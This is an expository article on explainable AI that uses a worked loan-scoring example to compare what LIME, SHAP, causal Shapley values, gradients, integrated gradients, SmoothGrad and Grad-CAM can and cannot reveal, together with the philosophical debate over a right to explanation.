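# Explaining AI decisions: what explanation methods can and cannot tell the people who must act on them

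## When people must act on an AI output without knowing what caused it

Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because many of the systems that score loan applicants, flag medical scans or rank job candidates are opaque models. People cannot follow how an opaque model turns an input into an output, either because the process is too complex or the owner keeps it secret. For example, a loan officer may see only a score, while the applicant may receive only a refusal letter.

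A small invented example makes the problem exact. A bank scores applicants on two features, the field's word for the inputs to a model. One feature, a, is regularity of income, and the other, b, is freedom from debt. Each runs from 0 to 1. The model is

f(a, b) = 20 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

and the bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has very irregular income and heavy debts, so a = 0 and b = 0. The score is 20, and the bank refuses.

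The last term, 30ab, adds nothing unless both features are above zero. Someone with perfectly regular income and the same heavy debts scores 40. Someone with no debts and the same irregular income scores 30. Someone with perfectly regular income and no debts scores 80. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that anyone could read at a glance. Here the formula is given, so a reader can check whether an explanation of the refusal matches what the model computed. Researchers call that match faithfulness.

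### Three questions inside one "why"

When the applicant asks the bank why it said no, they could be asking what in the model's calculation produced a score of 20, what makes people in their position default on loans, or whether the bank was justified in refusing.

The model question and the world question both call for a causal account, which states what produced an outcome and implies what would have happened had that cause been different. But they concern different systems. Suppose that most of the bank's past defaults came from long illness, and that illness also made people's income irregular. Regularity of income then predicts repayment well, and the bank can make money from it. If a healthy seasonal worker persuades an employer to pay the same annual wage in twelve equal instalments, a rises from 0 to 1 and the score rises by at least 20 points, but the risk of default does not change.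 It is therefore true that irregular income lowered the worker's score but false that irregular income makes people default, and accurate prediction does not reveal the difference. The philosopher Alex John London cites a hospital model that linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission, from which a doctor can learn nothing about how to keep the patient out of hospital.

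Full answers to both of those questions would still leave the justification question open. The bank may have recorded the debts of someone with the same name, or the law may forbid the bank to use one of the inputs. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after the model has produced its output, can show which inputs influenced a prediction. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that it cannot show whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. The developers may also have chosen the wrong thing to predict. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite a well-known case in which developers used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A perfectly faithful explanation of such a model would describe how it predicts costs, although it should be predicting needs.

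### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A loan officer who can override the score must decide each time whether to follow it. Following an AI output when it is wrong is called overreliance, but overriding a correct one is also a mistake. Knowing what the model left out probably helps the officer most. If the applicant started a permanent job last week and the score reflects the past two years, the officer has a specific reason to discount it. A doctor looking at a flagged scan also needs to know what the model left out.

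The applicant is the decision subject, the person the bank is deciding about, and may want recourse or contestability. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision later by changing one's circumstances. Contestability is the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Information that helps with one can be useless for the other. For example, "With regular income and no debts you would score 80" gives the applicant a plan for the next few years, but if the debts on file belong to somebody else, it does not reveal the error.

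Auditors and supervisors care about the model as a whole, across everyone it scores. Huang and Grote think justification belongs at this level. In their account, developers and the institutions that use a model must show that it is reliable. Experts document, validate and monitor it, and the public is entitled to assurance that this work exists and meets a proper standard. Contestability instead leaves the decision subject to find the error, which is hard to do from a one-line letter.

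These purposes differ even on whether an explanation has to be true. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest that a person puzzled by a service robot may be better off with a plausible explanation that is easy to grasp than with the true one. Investigators and compliance staff need an account drawn from the process that made the decision, including how training shaped it. An end user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they are seeing.

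### Whether a causal account is needed at all

London (2019) argues that where knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in medicine, careful testing deserves more trust than explanation. Many medical treatments work for reasons nobody knows. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and why lithium steadies mood remains uncertain. Treatments with good explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", and argues that regulators should confine each system to the specific task on which it has been validated, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and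 keep checking it after deployment.

This is a strong argument about justification, and it doesn't depend on answering the model question or the world question, but it has limits. Tested accuracy is an average, and equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If one model refuses the applicant and another approves, their accuracy doesn't show which is right. Testing is also harder for a bank than for a drug company, because a bank observes repayment only from the people it lent to. And models that do very well in training sometimes fail in use, as Huang and Grote note, because the population has changed or because the model relied on a confounder (something that happened to occur with the outcome in the training data). They add that explanations may be a less efficient way to catch such failures than better data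 preparation or software that detects unfamiliar inputs.

Some replies come from within medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. If they do, London's own test favours providing them, but only experiments on clinicians can settle whether they do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

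London's patient and the doctor both want the correct diagnosis, but the loan applicant wants the loan, and an accurate refusal does not tell the applicant what to change to get it.

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019) starts from the same drugs but reaches a more worried conclusion. A society takes on intellectual debt when it uses answers that work without knowing why they work. People used aspirin from 1897 but had no explanation of why it worked until 1995. Zittrain argues that machine learning extends this debt from drug discovery to almost every field at once.

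One problem is that without a theory of how a system works, nobody can predict how it will handle unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways people could not see, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the recogniser classified it as a rifle from every angle. This matters for London's position because a system can pass every ordinary test of accuracy and still fail when someone sets out to fool it.

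Another problem arises when systems use each other's outputs. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered an unremarkable used biology book for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other's set its price at 127.059% of the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. This case supports Zittrain's argument less well than the turtle example does, because both pricing rules were simple and explaining either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

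Zittrain worries most that research will drift towards answers without theory, and that companies will hold the data and models where academics who might supply the theory cannot reach them. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of where society relies on unexplained answers, with academic copies or escrow of widely used data sets and algorithms. Zittrain does not object to intellectual debt in itself, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. Zittrain credits a deeper objection to the philosopher David Weinberger, which is that some predictable relationships in nature may not reduce to any theory a person could hold in mind, in which case the debt could never be repaid.

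Human decision-makers are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. No checker would give grooming as the reason. People misread their own motives and make up respectable reasons afterwards. The paper also reviews research that finds judges about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors. Zerilli and colleagues therefore suspect a double standard when, for example, a UK House of Lords committee calls it unacceptable to deploy AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation".

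Zerilli and colleagues would instead ask of machines what people ask of each other. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice without an account of her neurons. A bank's system should likewise disclose which factors counted, how heavily, and what would have changed the result. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation but object to versions that demand the system's "innards". They accept stricter standards for both humans and machines where the stakes are higher. They would probably also accept a stricter standard for machines alone if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

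Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people are but still rejects the double standard argument. Hill argues that people's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are much alike, so others know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems vary with their data, design and goals, change quickly, and may conceal forms of discrimination that nobody has thought to look for. Part of Hill's case rests on fears that AI could destroy humanity, which a credit model hardly raises, but the point about discrimination still applies. Hill gives no measurements to show that people's mental processes are so alike, and loan officers with different prejudices look like a counterexample. Everyday reasons can also hide errors. If a software fault records wages paid every four weeks as irregular, a list of weighted factors will repeat the mistake as "irregular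 income", and only someone who inspects the calculation will find it.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the fullest case that people are owed explanations of decisions about them. The argument rests on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to those who set the rules, plan their conduct around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest is weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and credit is one of Vredenburgh's recurring examples. Evidence without an explanation often isn't enough. Kyle Behm was turned down for a series of low-skill jobs after personality tests, and learned from a friend that he had scored "red". He could act on that information because his father was a retired lawyer, who filed a discrimination complaint, but most people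 don't have that kind of help.

Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people the relevant rules in high-level terms, the reasons for those rules, and an account of what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repayment. That account answers the world question. Vredenburgh deliberately leaves out the causal history of the individual decision. General rules can be enough for people to contest a decision. For example, the Australian government sent out mistaken debt notices because its software assumed that welfare claimants earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could challenge their notices without knowing anything more about their own case. For those who cannot use such information unaided, Vredenburgh adds free experts and advocates, similar to caseworkers. Where the stakes are high and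 an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, the right to explanation can rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations required by the right to explanation are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and would judge those systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Judging by outcomes would reveal a model that refuses too many people, but it offers little to a person whom a generally good model has wrongly refused.

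The loan model shows how high-level rules can leave out what an applicant needs to know. Suppose the bank truthfully announces that regular income and low debt both raise the score. An applicant spends two years securing perfectly regular income, with debts unchanged, but the bank refuses them again with a score of 40. The announcement left out the term that multiplies the two features. A free adviser who had seen many such refusals might spot the pattern, and Vredenburgh relies on advisers to do this. Without such an adviser, the applicant needs a faithful answer to the model question.

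### The main families of method

- Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, usually by comparison with a reference input (or baseline) such as an average applicant, and its best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, work by running the model on many altered inputs.
- Gradient methods and heat maps, common for images, attribute an output by calculating how sharply it responds to small changes in each input or pixel.
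- Counterfactual explanations state which changes to the input would have changed the decision.
- Interpretable models are simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation, so they need no separate explanation.
- Language models can write explanations of their own answers, including a chain of thought, the reasoning that appears before the answer.
- Tracing methods look inside a neural network for internal features, patterns of activity that stand for something, or follow an output back to the training examples that shaped it.

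## How LIME and SHAP divide a score among its inputs

LIME and SHAP, the best-known feature attribution tools, need only the scores that a model returns for altered versions of a case, so they can explain a secret model as long as someone can query it.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular case. LIME works in four steps:

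1. Make many copies of the case and change some of the inputs in each at random. For a text this means deleting words, and for a photograph it means greying out patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted copies, using only a handful of inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

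The width changes the fitted model for the loan applicant, who has a = 0 and b = 0. If only copies very close to the applicant count, the product term 30ab is almost zero, and the fitted model is 20 + 20a + 10b, so regular income matters twice as much as freedom from debt. If copies spread evenly from 0 to 1 all count equally, the best fit is 12.5 + 35a + 25b, and regular income matters only 1.4 times as much. Both fits get some scores wrong. The narrow one predicts 50 for someone with regular income and no debts, whose actual score is 80. The wide one predicts 12.5 for the applicant, whose actual score is 20.

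According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), changing the width can reverse the sign of a coefficient, so that an input seems to raise the score at one width and lower it at another. The paper suggests large widths because all the coefficients vanish at very small ones. But at a very large width every copy gets the same weight, and the explanation is no longer local. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes a related "switch-off" effect, in which coefficients drop to zero. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many other ways researchers have proposed to choose the copies. One variant concentrates on copies near the decision boundary, and another estimates the distribution of the real data and samples from it.

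Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten inputs for any case, so they knew which inputs it should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They also noted that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour can't be described in the chosen terms. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why.

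### Shapley values average over every order

SHAP replaces the choices LIME leaves open with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's winnings among players who may achieve more together than separately. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the case's score and the score of a reference input.

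Suppose the reference is someone with regular income and no debts, who scores 80. The applicant scores 20, so there are −60 points to divide among the inputs. One way to divide them is to start from the reference and switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how the score changes. But the change recorded for each input depends on the order in which the inputs are switched.

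| Order of switching | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 80 to 30: −50 | 30 to 20: −10 |
| Debts, then income | 40 to 20: −20 | 80 to 40: −40 |
| Average | −35 | −25 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. To write it for n inputs, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. Then the contribution of input i is

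φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in score from switching i after the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs, each possible set gets a weight of one half, which gives the averages in the table.

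The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. In any single order, the score moves step by step from the reference's to the applicant's, so the changes add up to that difference, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total. Here, −35 and −25 add up to −60.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must account exactly for the model's output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME with its usual settings breaks at least one of these conditions. The wide fit above breaks the first because it gives the applicant 12.5 instead of the model's score. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's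 regression produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. It estimates the values from a limited number of sets of inputs, because calculating them exactly for 30 inputs would take more than 500 million sets for each input.

### The reference decides which reasons appear

The three conditions don't determine which reference to use. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who has regular income and the same heavy debts, and who scores 40. Then there are only −20 points to divide. Income gets all −20 and debts get 0, because the applicant and the reference have the same debts.

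Both answers are correct. One explains why the applicant scores less than an ideal customer, and it includes debts as a reason for refusal. The other leaves debts out because it compares the applicant with a steady earner who owes just as much. Debts can also drop out when the reference is an average customer. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so an input at the average gets zero however large its weight. Anyone turning these numbers into a list of reasons, as American lenders must supply when they refuse credit, has to choose a reference first.

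The numbers are also a poor guide to what the applicant should do. Perfectly regular income would raise the score only to 40, and the bank would refuse again. An applicant who took the −35 for income as the number of points to be gained would expect a score of 55, enough for approval. The −35 is an average of −50, which applies to people without debts, and −20, which applies to people with heavy debts, like this applicant. The other 15 of the 35 points are income's half of the product term, and the applicant cannot recover them without also paying off debts.

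### Two ways to fill in a missing input

In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with a sample of past cases instead of with one person. When it treats an input as missing, it fills the gap with values from the sample and averages the resulting scores. Marginal averaging takes those values from everyone in the sample, while conditional averaging takes them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs that are not missing.

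Marginal and conditional averaging agree when inputs are independent, but not when they are correlated. Suppose half of the bank's sample has regular income and no debts, and the other half has irregular income and heavy debts, so the average score is 50. Marginal averaging gives the applicant −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debts. It uses scores for irregular income with no debts and for regular income with heavy debts, although nobody in the sample has either combination. Conditional averaging gives −15 to each input, because knowing either one reveals the other.

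Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but used marginal ones as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the definition was wrong and should have used marginal averages. In their example, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, marginal averaging gives the first input a credit of ½ and the second 0. Conditional averaging gives each of them ¼, so an input that the model never uses gets half the credit.

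Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default from LendingClub loan records, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from marginal rather than conditional averaging. This is good evidence that conditional values mislead applicants about the model, but weaker evidence in favor of marginal values, because the model was a logistic regression. In such a model, the input that marginal SHAP ranks first is the one that changes the prediction most when set to its average. The bank's formula, by contrast, has a product term, and an applicant who makes the top-ranked change is still refused.

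Conditional averaging did better for learning about the data in a simulation by Chen and colleagues. The simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values identified more of the 40 because the model tended to use only a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional averaging spread the credit to the others. Conditional averaging can also show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive input that its developers left out.

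### Causes of the score are not causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues explicitly treat the inputs as causes of the algorithm's output and make no claim about causation outside the computer. Marginal SHAP therefore shows how inputs affect the model's output, not how they affect events in the world. The seasonal worker who arranges twelve equal payments gets a better SHAP value for income but is no more likely to repay. Conditional averaging uses real-world correlations between inputs, but these don't show whether irregular income leads to debt, debt leads to irregular income, or illness leads to both.

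Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add that missing information. They calculate how the average prediction would change if someone set an input to the applicant's value and the inputs that depend on it changed in response. This separates an input's direct effect on the score from its indirect effect through other inputs. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals respectively. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal version also gave credit to the season, so it explained the cool autumn day differently from the mild winter day.

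The user has to supply at least a partial order of causes, and decide whether inputs on the same level influence each other or share a hidden cause. These assumptions can determine the answer, even when the model and data stay the same. In the sample where regular income and freedom from debt always go together, assuming that income affects debts gives −20 for income and −10 for debts. Assuming that debts affect income gives −12.5 for income and −17.5 for debts, so debts become the main reason. The order is sometimes obvious, as when the season affects the temperature, but a bank would often have to guess. Even with the right order, the method explains the predicted score, not whether the applicant will default.

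### Inputs that help without predicting anything

A model can also depend on an input that has no relation to what it predicts. Suppose a person's bank balance reflects both how reliably they repay and how recently they were paid, and that payday has nothing to do with repayment. Reliability adds +1 or −1 to the balance, and the payday effect adds another +1 or −1.

| Customer | Outcome | Balance | Payday effect | Balance minus payday effect |
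|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Repays | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Repays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Cara | Defaults | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dev | Defaults | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The balance alone cannot separate Ben from Cara. The payday effect alone does not help predict repayment, because at each of its values one person repays and the other does not. But the balance minus the payday effect correctly predicts whether each person repays. The payday effect is a suppressor variable, an input that helps the model only by removing noise from another input.

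To explain Ben's favourable score of 1, we take all four customers as the sample, so both inputs and the score average 0. Marginal SHAP gives Ben's balance 0 and the payday effect +1, so all the credit goes to an input that is unrelated to repayment. Conditional SHAP gives each input ½. LIME fits a linear model to one that is already linear, and gives the two inputs coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives general formulas for a two-input problem of this kind and finds that LIME, both versions of SHAP and several other popular methods give weight to the suppressor.

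Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this undermines most of what people want from explanations. If age has no bearing on a disease, a doctor who sees a high number for age may reject a good model that uses age only to correct blood pressure for its normal change with age. A large number for sex in a hiring model may mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another input. The usual tests of faithfulness don't help, because they check whether removing an input makes predictions worse, and removing a suppressor does.

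SHAP's explanation of Ben's score is right about the model, which does use the payday effect. Changing that entry alone would change the score. But the explanation fails as advice, because if Ben's employer moved payday, the balance would move as well and the score would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input.

Some methods, such as Pattern, avoid the problem. Pattern measures how each input varies with the model's output across the data. In the example, the balance rises with the score but the payday effect is uncorrelated with it, so Pattern gives the payday effect zero. However, Pattern needs the data as well as the model, and the proof by Wilming and colleagues covers only a linear problem with two inputs. They also expect some real suppressors to be at least slightly related to the outcome.

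### Methods disagree with each other, and with themselves

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting results. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

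Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, checking whether they picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was much better in some other cases, such as on images, where the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

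*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such comparisons are uninformative. Methods that use different references or fill in missing inputs differently compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". The loan example supports this, since −35 and −25 against one reference and −20 and 0 against another are both correct. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every desirable property. But this defence does little to help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and doesn't know which quantity it reports. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ranked them differently. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP.

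The same method can also give different explanations of the same decision, because both LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case, keeping the model fixed and drawing a new comparison sample of 100 people each time. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, with a neural network as the model, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the sample reduced this only to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, one also about credit, the usual top input kept its place in 96–97% of runs.

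The SHAP values themselves barely changed between runs. The ranking probably shifted because several inputs had nearly equal values, so small changes could reorder them. Even some confident predictions had unstable explanations. Summarising the comparison sample by a few cluster centres made the results much steadier, but the top three inputs then often differed from those found with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. This is slow, since one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

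This randomness can also distort research on explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how sorting a continuous input, such as income, into bands affects explanations. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of inputs more than the banding did, so a study without reruns could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the banding.

Retraining the model can also change the attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines equally accurate models that make the same decision about the same person but get different attributions. It warns that different attributions don't prove the models work differently inside. Haufe and colleagues add that a provider can make such explanations misleading on purpose.

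### What developers can still use them for

LIME's best results came from finding faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", a message-header word that appeared almost only in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. Removing many of these words before training lowered accuracy on the held-out posts to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations. Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion, each spending less than four minutes per round.

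In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

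These faults were large, so it didn't matter whether an input ranked first or third, and the developers could check what the explanation suggested. Checking also helps distinguish suppressors from faults. LIME would highlight both the snow and Ben's payday effect without distinguishing between them. But if a developer removes each input separately, retrains the model and tests it on new cases, the predictions should improve without the snow and get worse without the payday effect.

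## How gradients and heat maps attribute an output to its input

LIME and SHAP analyze a model by running it on many altered cases. Developers with access to a neural network's internals can avoid most of those runs by directly calculating how sensitive its output is to each input.

### The gradient is a slope at one point

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay put. For the loan model the slopes are

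∂f/∂a = 20 + 30b and ∂f/∂b = 10 + 30a

The applicant has a = 0 and b = 0, so the gradient is (20, 10), the same two numbers that LIME's narrow fit gave. If income became more regular by 0.01, the score would rise by 0.2 points. The same improvement in debts would add 0.1 points.

For someone with regular income and no debts, the product term raises the gradient to (50, 40).

In an image, every pixel is an input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to produce a saliency map, or heat map, which highlights the areas of a picture that mattered for a given class, such as "dog". One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels.

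A slope can also be zero for an input that strongly affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the slope is zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a path

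Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to start from a reference input, move in a straight line to the case, and add up the slopes on the way. For a case x and a reference x′, the attribution to input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. Suppose again that the reference has regular income and no debts. Along the line from (1, 1) to (0, 0), both inputs equal 1 − α, and each changes by −1 in total. So

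- income gets −∫₀¹ [20 + 30(1 − α)] dα = −(20 + 15) = −35
- debts get −∫₀¹ [10 + 30(1 − α)] dα = −(10 + 15) = −25

These add up to −60, the whole difference between the two scores. The gradient for income was 20 because that is the slope at the end of the line. The slope is 50 at the start and averages 35 along the line. An applicant who wants to know what a small change in income would do needs the slope at the end rather than the average.

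The attribution also depends on the path from the reference to the case. Changing income first and debts second would give −50 for income and −10 for debts. The Shapley value averages over all such orders, whereas integrated gradients change all the inputs together. The two methods agree for this model, but not for every model. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is always the smaller one along the line. The Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

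Their practical argument for the straight line is that it takes less computation. Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while changing the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also argued that only this method met certain conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

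The user still has to choose a reference. If it is a steady earner with the same heavy debts, integrated gradients give −20 for income and 0 for debts, as SHAP does. For images, the usual reference is a black picture. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference, so black pixels always get zero. When a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball is therefore missing from the heat map.

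### SmoothGrad averages many noisy maps

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took two versions of a photograph that a person could not tell apart and found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated strongly between them. They proposed averaging out the fluctuations:

1. Add random noise to every pixel, with a spread of about 10–20% of the full range of pixel values.
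2. Calculate the gradient map of the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, and average the maps. Beyond about 50 copies the picture hardly changes.

SmoothGrad gives the loan applicant (20, 10) again, because the noise averages out when the slopes are this simple. But half of the noisy copies would have a regularity of income below zero, which no applicant can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that copies outside the possible range cause some of the speckle that remains after SmoothGrad.

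Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, on 200 images, because nobody knew what the right map was. They acknowledged that the network might actually be using the scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would make the map less faithful. They also found that colouring choices had a large effect. Many maps show only the size of each number, not its sign. Such a map would show the applicant's −35 and −25 as two bright patches, without showing whether they helped or hurt.

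### Grad-CAM colours regions instead of pixels

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, is the usual heat map in medical imaging. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last layer of detectors produces a stack of coarse grids, often 14 × 14, and each grid Aᵏ records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

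1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and calculate the slope of its score y with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the slopes over each grid's Z cells to get one weight per pattern, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add the grids together, and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and lay it over the top in colour.

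Suppose one pattern has a weight of 2 and another has −1. A cell where their strengths are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appears bright on the map. A cell where only the second pattern appears, with strength 4, gets −4. The method sets negative scores to zero, so the map leaves out evidence against the class.

It also merges the patterns, so the bright cell shows that something there raised the score for "cat", but not which pattern it was. If a network flags an X-ray for a collapsed lung and the map highlights one side of the chest, the network may have responded to the edge of the lung or to a tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. The coarse grid makes this worse. In one recent chest model, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

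Selvaraju and colleagues saw that Grad-CAM could locate a cat but not show why the network called it a tiger cat. They therefore multiplied its map by one from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative slopes at each layer on the way back to the pixels. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes.

### Randomising the model to test the map

The stripes may have come from the photograph rather than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network to memorise them. That network hasn't learned how pictures relate to their correct labels, so its maps should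 differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the picture. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all relation to the original map's almost as soon as randomization began. Anyone looking at a map that didn't distinguish positive from negative values could have mistaken a randomized network's map for a trained network's.

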